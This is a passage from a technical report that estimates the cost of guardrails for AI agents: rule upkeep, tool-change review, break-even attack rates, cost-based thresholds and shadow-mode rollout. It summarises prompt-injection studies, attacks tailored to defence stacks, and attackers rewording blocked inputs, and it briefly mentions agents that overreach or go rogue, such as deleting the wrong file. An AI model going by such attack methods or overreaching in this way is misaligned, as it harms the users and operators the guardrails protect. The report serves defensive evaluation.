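*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a handwritten rule costs about $11, but the study didn't time anyone writing one. The work can be slow because written policies often omit details. In instruction files from 64 software projects, 73.6% of the policies that software could check left out something about the project or the task. For example, someone has to find out which command runs the tests before "Run the full test suite before committing" can become a rule.

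### Written rules that no setting can enforce

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often teams can turn security rules they have already written down into Claude Code settings. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions, extracted sentences containing words such as "never" or "must", and looked for built-in controls that could enforce each security rule without extra code.

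| Who judged the match | Standard | Rules with a matching control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 870 rules | Told to count uncertain cases as matches | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
| One security practitioner, sample | Control can target the right command, path or domain | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Two security practitioners, same sample, disagreements settled | Control covers the whole rule | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

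The model often accepted partial matches. For instance, Claude Code can block the command "npm publish", but it can't enforce a rule to run it only when cutting a release, because no setting can detect a release. It also can't enforce "never commit secrets", because no setting checks the content of a commit.

The strict figure is the better guide to upkeep, because with a partial match the team must either accept false blocks or write more code. At 4.4%, a team with 50 written security rules could turn about two into settings, and would have to write its own checks for the others or leave them to a model's judgement. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier also receives the file and may enforce some of those rules, though it will make some errors.

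The file doesn't show which rules have a control behind them, so someone has to compare each rule with the documentation. Yan didn't examine whether the teams had other protection, such as automated checks on new code. In a sample of files that an annotator read in full, the extraction found only 63 of the 95 security rules, so the percentages may not hold for rules phrased in other ways.

### Keeping up with changing tools

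Rules also go out of date. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies 11 of 14 policy layers in production systems as static, meaning they are set before deployment, and warns that such policies "age poorly as the agent's tool surface grows". Updating the rules automatically is not an easy alternative, given Progent's trouble with large tool sets.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured how often tools change on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Each server supplies one or more tools, and each tool has a description and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. Across 604 releases of 39 servers over 21 months, developers added 907 tools and changed the schemas of existing tools 1,197 times.

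The number of changes that someone has to review depends on the review policy. Reviewing every change to a tool's schema, title or description would have required 2,004 reviews of existing tools, and reviewing only schema changes would have required 1,197. Ameur and colleagues propose reviewing a change only if it might let the agent do more than before, which would have required 645 reviews, or about 0.8 per server per month.

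This average hides large differences between servers. The official servers had about one changed tool for every four releases, while popular third-party servers had almost five per release. The study sampled at most 20 releases per server, so it may have missed some changes.

One change in the sample shows why the reviews matter. Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a computer, added an input for choosing the shell, the program that interprets commands. Every old call still worked, but a guardrail rule written for one shell might not restrict what the agent could run in another.

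Agent software is unlikely to alert the team when a tool's definition changes. Ameur and colleagues could determine how six of eight MCP products respond when a tool starts accepting more inputs. None of the six asks the user to approve the tool again. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry over about a year, and none of the records contains the tools' definitions. A team therefore has to fetch the definitions from each server and compare them itself.

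Even then, it will miss changes in what a tool does when the tool's definition stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes one release of the database server DBHub that let a call alter data in read-only mode, and a later release that refused the same call. Only a test that runs the tool and inspects the result would reveal the difference.

### Retesting after a change

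A guardrail's error rates can change even if nobody edits it, as Argus's false alarms did when Kashyap and colleagues changed the agent's model.

Smaller changes may matter too. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary tool in AgentDojo a threatening name and description without changing what it did. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, benign utility on tasks that needed the tool fell from 33.93% to 28.57%, a loss of 5.36 points (95% interval 0.71 to 10.00).

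But utility on the other tasks rose by 5.24 points, although nothing they depended on had changed. Something else must have changed between the runs, perhaps the hosted model, and it could also explain the loss. The researchers call the utility effect "suggestive rather than established". The agent called the renamed tool in 99.6% of the relevant runs both before and after the change, so the loss didn't come from the agent avoiding the tool.

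Their evidence that names affect attack success is stronger. On ASB, replacing threatening tool names such as "DNSPoisoning" with neutral ones raised ASR by 11.67 points with GPT-5-mini and 13.21 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, counting only attacks the agent didn't refuse. All these tests were run on agents, not guardrails, but a guardrail that uses a language model reads the same names, so it would be sensible to retest it after renaming a tool.

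The rules also need tests. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tools against written policies, recommends measuring how many rules the tests exercise. It also recommends mutation tests, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule to see whether the tests fail. Once a team has such a test suite, most of the work of retesting is reading the failures.

### Ways to reduce upkeep, and what they cost elsewhere

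A team can avoid writing a policy from scratch by adapting an existing one. OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's automated reviewer. Companies can replace the section about their own organisation, and individual users can set their own policy. OpenAI advises anyone customising the policy to copy the full default text and adapt it. This saves most of the writing, but the copy presumably won't include later improvements to the default, so someone has to compare the two after each update.

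OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox when the reviewer handles many routine requests. A wider sandbox also leaves fewer disputed blocks to settle. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes the company doing this internally, with a configuration that automatically adds known development folders to the sandbox.

The saving comes from removing review, though, so the reviewer won't stop the agent from overwriting the wrong file in a newly added folder. OpenAI recommends exact command rules such as "cargo test", which tests a program, over broad ones such as "python" or "curl". Someone has to choose the folders and commands and reconsider them when projects change. Codex keeps transcripts of past reviews by default, so a team can base these choices on the most common requests.

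A team can also save engineers' time by replacing written rules with a language model's judgement, but this adds a running cost. *ToolGuardian* points out that a model uses tokens for every decision, while a written rule uses none once someone has specified it.

Agents can write the rules too. Zheng and colleagues had agents translate 607 policies into rules for ActPlane, which took 34 minutes and cost about $0.028 per rule. When they tested a sample of 38 rules, overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false positives. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, turn prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into formally verified rules. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than an earlier handwritten set. In both cases, the work shifts from writing rules to checking that each one does what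 the policy's author intended.

In CAITLYN, a filter by Liang and colleagues, a language model drafts a new rule after each missed attack, and software tests it. To pass, the rule must catch every sample of the attack and flag no more than one of five harmless texts. That is a weak test for false blocks, since a rule that flagged 20% of harmless texts would pass it about 74% of the time. A further step removes rules that are too broad.

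In the main experiment, 59 of 77 attempts produced no rule. The other 18 produced 24 rules, of which the filter kept four. The whole process used about 2.18 million tokens, or 545,000 per rule kept. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the four rules cost about $11 in total, far less than an engineer's time would cost.

With the new rules, the attack success rate on a set of unfamiliar attacks fell from about 78% to 39%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the percentages are consistent with a set of 200 attacks that includes the 100 used to prompt the new rules. In a separate test on attacks the rule writer had not seen, the detection rate rose only from 16% to 30%.

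CAITLYN also adds costs when it runs:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| False positives, AgentDojo | 0% |
| False positives, ASPI (conversations in which harmless replies resemble attacks) | 12.9–19.4% |
| False positives, shared pool of harmless texts | 2.8–3.2% |
| Delay per check | 2.1–2.5 seconds; 5.17 seconds in another run |
| Price per check | $0.0003–0.001 |

If false alarms are independent, a rate of 2.8% gives an agent that reads ten texts a 25% chance of at least one.

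New rules can cause more false positives. Liang and colleagues let an attacker who could read the four rules rewrite attacks that CAITLYN had blocked, and 38 rewritten attacks got through. Another round of new rules caught all 38, but the false-positive rate on harmless texts rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. CAITLYN runs some new rules in shadow mode, where they block nothing until they have gone seven days or 50 scans without a false positive and caught at least one attack. But 50 clean scans are too few to show that a rule rarely blocks legitimate text. CAITLYN saves the team time on writing rules, but the team has to spend some of that time watching for false blocks.

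### A yearly estimate for an agent with 30 tools

Suppose an agent uses 30 tools from six MCP servers and attempts 25,000 tasks a year, with 12 legitimate tool calls per task. The times in this estimate are also assumptions.

| Work | Count | Time each | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the guardrail | Once | 40 hours | 40 hours | — |
| Classify and test the tools | 30 tools | 1 hour | 30 hours | — |
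| Write the rules | 15 rules | 2 hours | 30 hours | — |
| Review changed tools | 58 changes a year | 30 minutes | 29 hours | 29 hours |
| Add new tools | 6 tools a year | 3 hours | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Retest after model changes | 3 changes a year | 12 hours | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Settle disputed blocks | 120 blocks a year | 20 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | | | 223 hours | 123 hours |

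Some of the counts are based on published data. Muruaga's office domain, with 32 tools, needed 15 rules, and six servers at Ameur and colleagues' rate of 0.8 reviews per server a month would need about 58 reviews a year. The count of disputed blocks uses auto mode's published false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, which gives 1,200 false blocks in 300,000 calls. It also assumes that the agent recovers from nine in ten of these without help.

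Each retest also costs $671 in computing, because it runs 610 tasks both with the guardrail, at $0.60 per run, and without it, at $0.50. Three retests cost about $2,000. If an engineer's hour costs $100, upkeep comes to about $24,300 in the first year and $14,300 in each later year. That is $0.97 per task in the first year and $0.57 afterwards, both several times the $0.10 that the guardrail adds to each run.

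Much of this cost doesn't depend on how many tasks the agent handles. With 2,500 tasks a year instead of 25,000, later upkeep would fall only to about $10,700, or $4.28 per task. For a small deployment, a guardrail with higher running costs and less upkeep could easily be cheaper.

The last entry is the most uncertain. If the agent recovered from only half of its false blocks, people would have to settle 600 a year, which would take 200 hours instead of 40 and raise the total for each later year to 283 hours.

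We can't tell from published evidence which of these totals is realistic. Muruaga counted rules but not hours, and used no production data. Ameur and colleagues counted the reviews that tool changes would trigger, but didn't measure how long a review takes or how many would be unnecessary. Liang and colleagues counted the tokens used to write rules, but not the time people spend supervising them. None of these studies reports how long it takes to connect a guardrail, retest it or resolve a complaint. A team can replace some of the guesses with its own data by timing the work on its first five tools and logging every disputed block for a month.

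## Weighing the costs against the harm prevented

A team can't add lost tasks, seconds, tokens and engineers' hours together until it puts a price on each. Once it has done so, it can compare the total with the losses that the guardrail prevents:

net benefit = tasks × attack rate × reduction in ASR × loss per successful attack − (lost tasks + computing + waiting + review + upkeep)

The attack rate is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and the reduction in ASR is the rate without the guardrail minus the rate with it. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even attack rate, at which the guardrail prevents exactly as much harm as it costs:

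break-even attack rate = total cost / (tasks × reduction in ASR × loss per successful attack)

### An invented month of 10,000 tasks

Suppose a company's agent attempts 10,000 office tasks a month. When it fails, an employee who costs $40 an hour spends six minutes doing the task by hand, so each failure costs $4.

| Cost | How it arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tasks | Completion falls from 80% to 77%: 300 tasks at $4 | $1,200 |
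| Computing | 5 cents per task | $500 |
| Waiting | 8 seconds per task, or 22.2 hours at $40 | $889 |
| Review | 270 blocked calls at one minute each, or 4.5 hours at $40 | $180 |
| Upkeep | 9 hours of an engineer's time at $100 | $900 |
| Total | | $3,669 |

Suppose also that the guardrail lowers ASR from 20% to 3% and that a successful attack costs $5,000 on average. The expected cost of an attempted attack then falls from $1,000 to $150, so the guardrail saves $850 per attempt. At a cost of $3,669 per 10,000 tasks, it breaks even at about 4.3 attempted attacks per 10,000 tasks.

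The table has no separate row for false blocks because other rows already include most of their costs. The 300 lost tasks include those ended by false blocks. The computing and waiting costs include retries after other false blocks, as long as the team measured whole tasks. Only the time people spend on blocked calls needs a separate row. At 12 calls per task and a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, the guardrail would make 480 false blocks a month. A team that charged another $4 for each would count these costs twice, adding $1,920 and raising the break-even to 6.6.

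Waiting is the most debatable row, since users who do other work during the wait lose very little. Without it, the break-even is 3.3 attacks per 10,000 tasks. Uncertainty about lost tasks matters only a little more. If the true fall in completion could be anywhere from 0 to 6 points, the break-even is between 2.9 and 5.7. Task volume has a larger effect because upkeep barely falls when there are fewer tasks. At 1,000 tasks a month and the same upkeep, the break-even rises to about 14.

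Review can also cost far more than $180. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that plan machine maintenance. At one setting, sending doubtful cases to a human planner adds $1.33 to the expected cost of each clean decision. That figure depends on an assumed rate for the planner. At $1.33 a task, review in the invented month would cost $13,300.

### Harm without an attacker

The formula so far leaves out the agent that deletes the wrong file on its own initiative. Preventing that adds a second benefit:

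tasks × rate of harmful overreach × share prevented × loss per incident

Overreach needs to be counted separately from attacks because a guardrail may catch it less often. In tests, for example, OpenAI's auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections. The typical loss from each may also differ.

Suppose the invented agent causes six such incidents a month at $800 each, and the guardrail prevents 80% of the damage. That saves $3,840 a month, which covers the guardrail's entire cost even if nobody attacks the agent.

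The calculation depends heavily on how often agents misbehave. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for rogue agents, 8.1% of the cases were rogue. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of them and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. A cruder detector, StaticGuard, caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78%. If every false alarm wasted a $4 task, false alarms would cost about $2.70 per rogue case caught with the judge and about $41 with StaticGuard. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic rate, but many deployed agents probably go rogue much less often. At one rogue case in 1,000, the judge's false alarms would cost about $235 per case caught, so it would be worth running only if the average incident cost more than that.

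### Fixed attacks overstate the saving

Researchers usually measure attack success rate (ASR) with a fixed set of attacks. A guardrail can stop those by recognising their wording, but real attackers can reword a message that fails, as the *AutoDojo* tests did. If stronger attacks raise the hypothetical guardrail's ASR from 3% to 15%, it saves only $250 per attack and needs about 15 attacks per 10,000 tasks to break even, up from about 4.

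Stronger attacks also raise the attack success rate of the unguarded agent, so a team needs to run them on the agent both with and without the guardrail. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *DefenseComposer* for three stacks, or combinations of defences that run in a set order. They wrote attacks for each stack with full knowledge of its defences, then replayed the same attacks on an agent with no defences.

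| Stack | Fixed attacks: ASR without → with | Tailored attacks: ASR without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, Tool Filter | 13.3% → 0.4% | 18% → 8% |
| Task Shield, CommandSans | 13.3% → 0.0% | 44% → 11% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield, CommandSans | 13.3% → 0.0% | 14% → 8% |

CommandSans and PromptArmor both remove suspicious text from tool results. With the four-defence stack, the reduction in ASR shrank from 13.3 points to 6, so if each successful attack costs $5,000, the saving per attack would fall from $665 to $300. The second stack's reduction grew, although its final ASR looks the worst of the three. Each figure for tailored attacks is based on 100 runs, and the attacks differed between stacks, so the stacks can't be ranked from this table.

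The starting point of 20% may also be too high for a current model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. For a model with a 0.5% attack success rate, even a perfect guardrail would save only $25 per attempt and would break even at 147 attempts per 10,000 tasks.

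The attack rate and the ASR in the formula must count the same unit, because one attacked task can contain many attempts. If each hostile message has an independent 3% chance of success and an attacker gets 20 of them into one task, the chance of at least one success is 46%. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, found that papers use "ASR" for different events, and recommends labels such as "per-message ASR" and "per-run ASR".

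### When no guardrail, or no agent, is cheaper

Researchers on intrusion detection worked through the same trade-off two decades ago. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended a method they had published in 2001. They express every cost as a multiple of the cost of responding to a false alarm. If p is the share of network sessions that are intrusions, f the false-positive rate, m the miss rate and C the cost of ignoring a real intrusion, the expected cost per session is:

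min[C × m × p, (1 − f)(1 − p)] + min[C × (1 − m) × p, f × (1 − p)]

The first minimum covers sessions without an alarm. The operator can ignore them and bear the cost of missed intrusions, or respond anyway and bear the cost of needless responses. The second minimum covers the same choice for sessions with an alarm. The policy with the lowest cost may therefore be to ignore every alarm, or to treat every session as an intrusion.

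In one example, a false alarm costs 1 unit and an unanswered intrusion costs 500. For one detector, ignoring every alarm costs least if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, and responding to every session costs least if more than 0.71% are. A 1998 evaluation funded by the US defence research agency DARPA fell between those limits, with 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions. At that rate, the detector's best setting catches 72% of intrusions and costs 0.009 units per session, compared with 0.033 for having no detector and never responding.

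An agent has the same three ranges. Without a guardrail, the invented agent's 8,000 completed tasks save $32,000 of employees' time, and each attack costs $1,000 on average. With the guardrail, the agent saves $30,800, the guardrail costs $2,469 in computing, waiting, review and upkeep, and each attack costs $150 on average. Leaving aside the agent's own running costs, the company does best without a guardrail below 4.3 attacks per 10,000 tasks and with one between 4.3 and 189. Above 189, it should switch the agent off, because attacks cost more than the agent saves after the guardrail's costs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which a firm does best not to deploy AI at all if breach losses are severe enough.

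*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a stricter limit on spending. It applies a 2002 result by the economists Gordon and Loeb, who showed that under broad assumptions the best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. At ten attacks a month, the unguarded agent's expected loss is $10,000, so the limit would be about $3,700, very close to the guardrail's cost. At six attacks a month, the guardrail would exceed the limit but still save more than it costs. This is possible because the limit applies to the best level of spending, and Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can choose any level. A guardrail that exceeds the limit may still be worth having, but a cheaper one would probably be a better choice.

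### Setting the threshold from the costs

The same prices can determine how cautious a guardrail should be. If a call has probability p of being harmful, allowing it costs p × C_allow on average, where C_allow is the cost of letting a harmful call through. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > C_block / (C_allow + C_block)

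In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) apply this standard rule to language models that review code changes. If accepting a bad change costs as much as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should reject any change with more than a 50% chance of failing. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 9.1%. At $4 for a false block and $5,000 for a harmful call, the threshold would be 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

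Putting the costs in the reviewer's prompt and letting the model decide can change its estimate of the probability of failure, which shouldn't depend on the costs. Kudum and colleagues tested four models on 720 code changes, half of which had failed their tests. They asked for a probability of failure and a decision on the same changes under both equal costs and the 10:1 ratio. The probability moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, but much of that was ordinary variation between runs. Compared with repeats of an unchanged prompt, the additional movement was 2.0 to 6.8 points, and for one of the four models it was too small to distinguish from noise.

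The models that knew about the 10:1 costs still did worse than a policy of rejecting every change. Their decisions cost 1.4 to 3.7 points for each pair of good and bad changes, while rejecting everything would have cost 1 point. Applying the 9.1% threshold in code to the probabilities the same models had given under equal costs reduced the cost to between 1.00 and 1.13. Under the 10:1 costs, three of the models had lowered their risk estimates on average, which made bad changes more likely to pass.

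Kudum and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model only to estimate risk and applying the costs in code. That removes one source of error but can't make a weak reviewer accurate. With a second model's score added, this design accepted 58% to 68% of changes when the costs were equal and none when the cost ratio was 10:1. An agent guardrail with a ratio of 1,250:1 needs far finer risk estimates, because a reviewer that never gives a risk below 0.1% would block every call.

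A team can choose between settings using their measured error rates, as Ulvila and Gaffney do, instead of relying on stated probabilities. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first stage of auto mode's classifier alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of legitimate calls and missed 6.6% of harmful ones, compared with 0.4% and 17% for both stages together. If one in ten false blocks loses a task worth $4, a false block costs 40 cents on average. If a harmful call costs $5,000, using the first stage alone is then cheaper once more than about one call in 16,000 is harmful. If a harmful call costs $50, as much everyday overreach might, that threshold rises to about one in 160. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from different test sets, but they show why a coding assistant and a payments agent may need different settings of the same guardrail.

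### How a single score can pick the wrong guardrail

Many papers combine utility and security into one number instead of assigning values to costs and harms. The defence quality score used by Wen and colleagues multiplies benign utility by the share of attacks that fail, as does "net resilient performance" in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024). *Kairos* (2026) still uses this measure as the main one for a new defence, which scores 82.8 on AgentDojo against 69.2 for Progent.

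Wen and colleagues' own AgentDojo results show how the score can mislead a buyer choosing between Progent and DRIFT.

| Measure | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 63.42% | 58.48% |
| Utility under attack | 47.04% | 47.91% |
| ASR | 7.17% | 1.29% |
| Benign utility × (1 − ASR) | 58.87 | 57.73 |
| Utility under attack × (1 − ASR) | 43.67 | 47.29 |

Progent has the higher defence quality score. It completes 494 more tasks per 10,000 than DRIFT, which are worth $1,976 at the invented company's prices. DRIFT's lower ASR saves $294 more per attack, so if other costs are equal, DRIFT is the better choice above about 7 attacks per 10,000 tasks. A company with 10,000 tasks and 20 attacks a month would lose about $3,900 a month if it followed the score and chose Progent.

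Multiplying utility by attack resistance goes wrong because it fixes the exchange rate between them. At 60% utility, one more point of attack success rate (ASR) lowers the score as much as losing 0.6 points of completed tasks. If a completed task is worth $4 and a successful attack loses $5,000, that rate is correct only at about 5 attacks per 10,000 tasks.

The choice of utility figure can also reverse the ranking, as the last row shows. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) keeps the name "net resilient performance" but multiplies by utility under attack instead of benign utility, on the grounds that results without an attack don't carry over to hostile conditions. On open-ended tasks, *Kairos* lowers benign utility only from 53.3% to 51.7%, but it lowers utility under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. The original score leaves out that 18-point loss. *AgentAntibody* (2026) uses the harmonic mean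 of security and utility under attack, which penalises a guardrail that is strong on one and weak on the other.

A score that combines several measures can also reward a guardrail for blocking everything. If security, utility and efficiency counted equally, a guardrail that instantly blocked every request could get 100, 0 and 100, for an average of 67. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) weights these three equally, but it limits the problem by counting the acceptance of harmless requests as part of security. Two of the defences it tested reached 0% ASR while rejecting every harmless prompt, and they looked efficient partly because they ended requests instead of completing them.

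Weights can at least vary with the user. *HARP* (2026), a study of harm in multi-agent systems, suggests giving more weight to security in finance, and more to utility and speed in customer support where nothing irreversible can happen. The cost-benefit formula also uses weights, but they are prices and attack rates that a company can check.

### Charts and minimum requirements

A chart of unbeaten options avoids choosing weights. It leaves out any option that another one matches on every measure and beats on at least one. Chen and colleagues charted 66 configurations this way, testing each on 40 AgentDojo tasks without attacks and 240 with them. Here are six of them, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

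| Defences | Tasks completed (of 40) | ASR | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 13.3% | 15.2 |
| Delimiters, Tool Filter | 31 | 0.4% | 22.6 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor | 23 | 2.9% | 545.6 |
| Paraphrasing, FocusAgent | 20 | 11.3% | 250.4 |
| Task Shield, CommandSans | 20 | 0.0% | 934.7 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield, CommandSans | 2 | 0.0% | 10.8 |

Delimiters with Tool Filter beats the third and fourth rows on every measure, so a buyer can discard both. The buyer can't rule out the last row the same way, even though it completes only two tasks, because no other row combines zero ASR with such short runs. Those runs are probably short because the agent fails early. The last row's ASR is lower than that of Delimiters with Tool Filter by one attack in 240. At the invented prices, the four-defence stack would be the better choice only if about one task in seven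 contained an attack.

The choice of measures also affects which stacks are unbeaten. When Chen and colleagues compared stacks on completion, ASR and tokens, eight of the nine unbeaten stacks had only one or two defences. They then replaced ASR with the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent called any tool that can change something outside itself. With that measure, six of the unbeaten stacks had three defences. It catches partial damage, but it also counts payments and messages that the user asked for, so it favours stacks that stop the agent from doing much.

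*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) also argues for assessing robustness, utility and cost separately. In its tests, a defensive prompt made all ten models more robust but less useful. The size of both effects varied widely between models, and no single model was best overall.

Minimum requirements narrow the choice further, but they can be arbitrary near the boundary. Requiring at least 60% benign utility and at most 5% ASR would exclude Progent and DRIFT, leaving only AgentSys, Wen and colleagues' own defence, out of the 11 in their results. DRIFT would miss the utility requirement by 1.5 points and be excluded however many attacks the company faces. Ulvila and Gaffney object similarly to fixed targets for false alarms, and to scores that summarise a detector's whole range of settings in one number, because neither accounts for what mistakes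 cost or how often intrusions happen.

Requirements work best for limits that are hard to express in money, such as a legal duty or the longest delay customers will tolerate. It makes sense to apply these requirements first, then discard every option that another one beats, and then estimate the cost of the rest at several attack rates.

### Rare, very large losses

Very different risks can have the same average loss of $5,000. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost $500 each and the other costs $4.5 million. With five attacks a month, about 12 a year succeed against an unguarded agent, and there is a 1.2% chance that one of those costs $4.5 million. The guardrail lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

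On average, the guardrail saves $51,000 a year and costs $44,000. But in roughly 99 years out of 100, the company would lose only about $6,000 without it, so its own records would make the guardrail look like a waste of money. The average also understates the guardrail's value to a company that a $4.5 million loss would bankrupt. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* therefore treats expected loss as a lower bound on what insecurity costs an organisation with ordinary risk preferences. A company that a single loss could bankrupt should set a separate limit on the yearly chance of such a loss, say 0.2%, and reject any setup that exceeds it.

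Limiting the loss directly may be cheaper than detecting attacks. If a payment limit made the $4.5 million loss impossible, the average successful attack would cost $500 and the guardrail's break-even point would rise to 43 attacks per 10,000 tasks. Faster repair also limits the loss. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a model of attackers and defenders to show that better response can shorten the time a system stays compromised even if break-ins are just as frequent.

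Losses also differ between tasks. In *ConfGuard*'s maintenance example, the loss from a missed attack is an inspection if the machine is healthy, but the machine itself if it is near the end of its life. A company whose agent both answers routine questions and pays suppliers should do the calculation separately for each task, because an average would probably lead it to overprotect the questions and underprotect the payments.

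### When nobody knows the attack rate

Few companies know how often anyone attacks their agents. The break-even rate makes this less of a problem, because a company only has to judge whether the true attack rate is above or below it.

Surveys of the public web give a rough starting point for estimating the harm a guardrail prevents. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. The sites' own operators had placed about 80% of them. Many were meant to confuse or identify AI crawlers, for example by telling them to return random numbers. In tests on 13 models, at most 8% of attempts worked when the model received plain text, and about 1% or fewer worked when it also received the page's structure.

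At 8 pages per million, an agent would have to read more than 50 random pages per task to encounter 4.3 injections in 10,000 tasks, and few of those injections could cause a $5,000 loss. Attacks alone may therefore not justify the invented guardrail for an agent that only browses the open web. But the survey's rate is a poor guide to other agents. A keyword search misses attacks with unfamiliar wording, and the survey didn't cover private email or shared documents, where an attacker can target a particular company.

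The rate can also change quickly. Google found that malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. If that pace continued, the rate would double in about eight months. Most of the attempts were simple experiments or pranks.

A guardrail may affect the rate of attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency* models attackers who give up once the defence is strong enough. The formula would then understate the guardrail's benefit, because it assumes the same number of attacks with and without it. Giving up seems more likely for an attacker who studies one company than for someone who plants text on a web page for any agent that reads it.

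If the plausible range of attack rates includes the break-even, the company can often lower the break-even by running the guardrail on fewer tasks. Suppose only 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks involve material that an outsider could have written. Running the guardrail only on those would cut the monthly cost from $3,669 to about $1,450, assuming upkeep stays the same and the other costs fall in proportion to the number of tasks. The guardrail would then pay for itself at two attacks a month instead of five, but it would no longer stop the agent's own mistakes on the other 8,000 tasks.

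## Testing on live traffic and reporting the result

Most of the figures in a break-even calculation are guesses until a company runs the guardrail on its own agent's traffic. It's safest to do this in stages, because an untested guardrail can stop a lot of work in a day.

Suppose 5,000 employees give a company's agent 100,000 tasks a month, with 12 tool calls per task. The company might plan the release like this:

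| Stage | What to measure | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode (the guardrail records decisions but blocks nothing) | False blocks per call and per task; delay per check; checks that return no decision | False blocks on more than 1% of legitimate calls or in more than 10% of tasks |
| Small randomised group | Tasks completed; time and money per task; what the agent does after a block; users who switch the guardrail off | A confidence interval that includes a loss of 5 points or more; more than 20% of users switching off |
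| Wider release | The same measures for each team and tool; disputed blocks | Any of these limits exceeded in a large team; more disputes than staff can settle |
| Retesting after a change | Requests that must always succeed; planted attacks; a fresh audit of live calls | A required request blocked; an attack that the old version caught getting through |

The limits are invented, and a company should set its own before anyone looks at the data, because the people who built the guardrail usually want it to pass. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes setting limits in advance for a detector that checks an agent's finished reports for errors presented as facts. The detector runs on one researcher's system and doesn't block tool calls, but a guardrail could easily have the same problems.

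On its first shadow run, the detector flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the detector flagged nothing for the next 26 days. While preparing to turn the detector on, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the on switch, so the detector would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. After that repair, the first day's report labeled the detector's verdicts as affecting quality scores, but a second fault kept them from doing so.

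The detector then flagged nothing in 12 days of enforcement. Wu's rules did not allow reporting this as perfect precision, because precision is undefined when there are no alarms. A disconnected guardrail would also have flagged nothing, so after turning on enforcement, a team should send a harmless test call that the guardrail has to block. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes another safeguard, a gateway that shows administrators which version of the rules they have saved and which is in force.

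### What shadow mode can measure

A team can begin by replaying old traffic. *CrabTrap* (Franceschi, 2026) describes a tool from the finance company Brex that checks every web request an agent makes. In minutes, the tool can replay thousands of past requests against a draft policy and list the decisions that would change. It can also draft a policy from a few days of traffic. Franceschi reports that such policies agreed with human judgement on the vast majority of requests held back for testing, but gives no figure. If an agent already oversteps regularly, a policy drafted from its traffic may allow it to continue.

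The next step is to run the new rules beside the existing ones. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to do this for agents' tool calls. The software counts the requests that a trial rule matches and the requests whose outcome it would have changed. The second count is more useful because an existing rule may already block some of the same requests. If that count stays at zero, AWS treats it as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. The software also counts incomplete evaluations, which a team should check before relying on that result.

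For guardrails with a confidence threshold, AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks. A team without labelled data can review samples of requests with high, medium and low scores before choosing the threshold.

In shadow mode, as in the observe mode of *Mind the GAP* (2026), the agent receives the same prompts and tool responses as it would with no guardrail, so the log doesn't record how it would react to a block. Enforcing the first block might also have changed the rest of the session, so the number of tasks with at least one false block is more reliable than the total number of false blocks.

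### An audit of 50,000 calls

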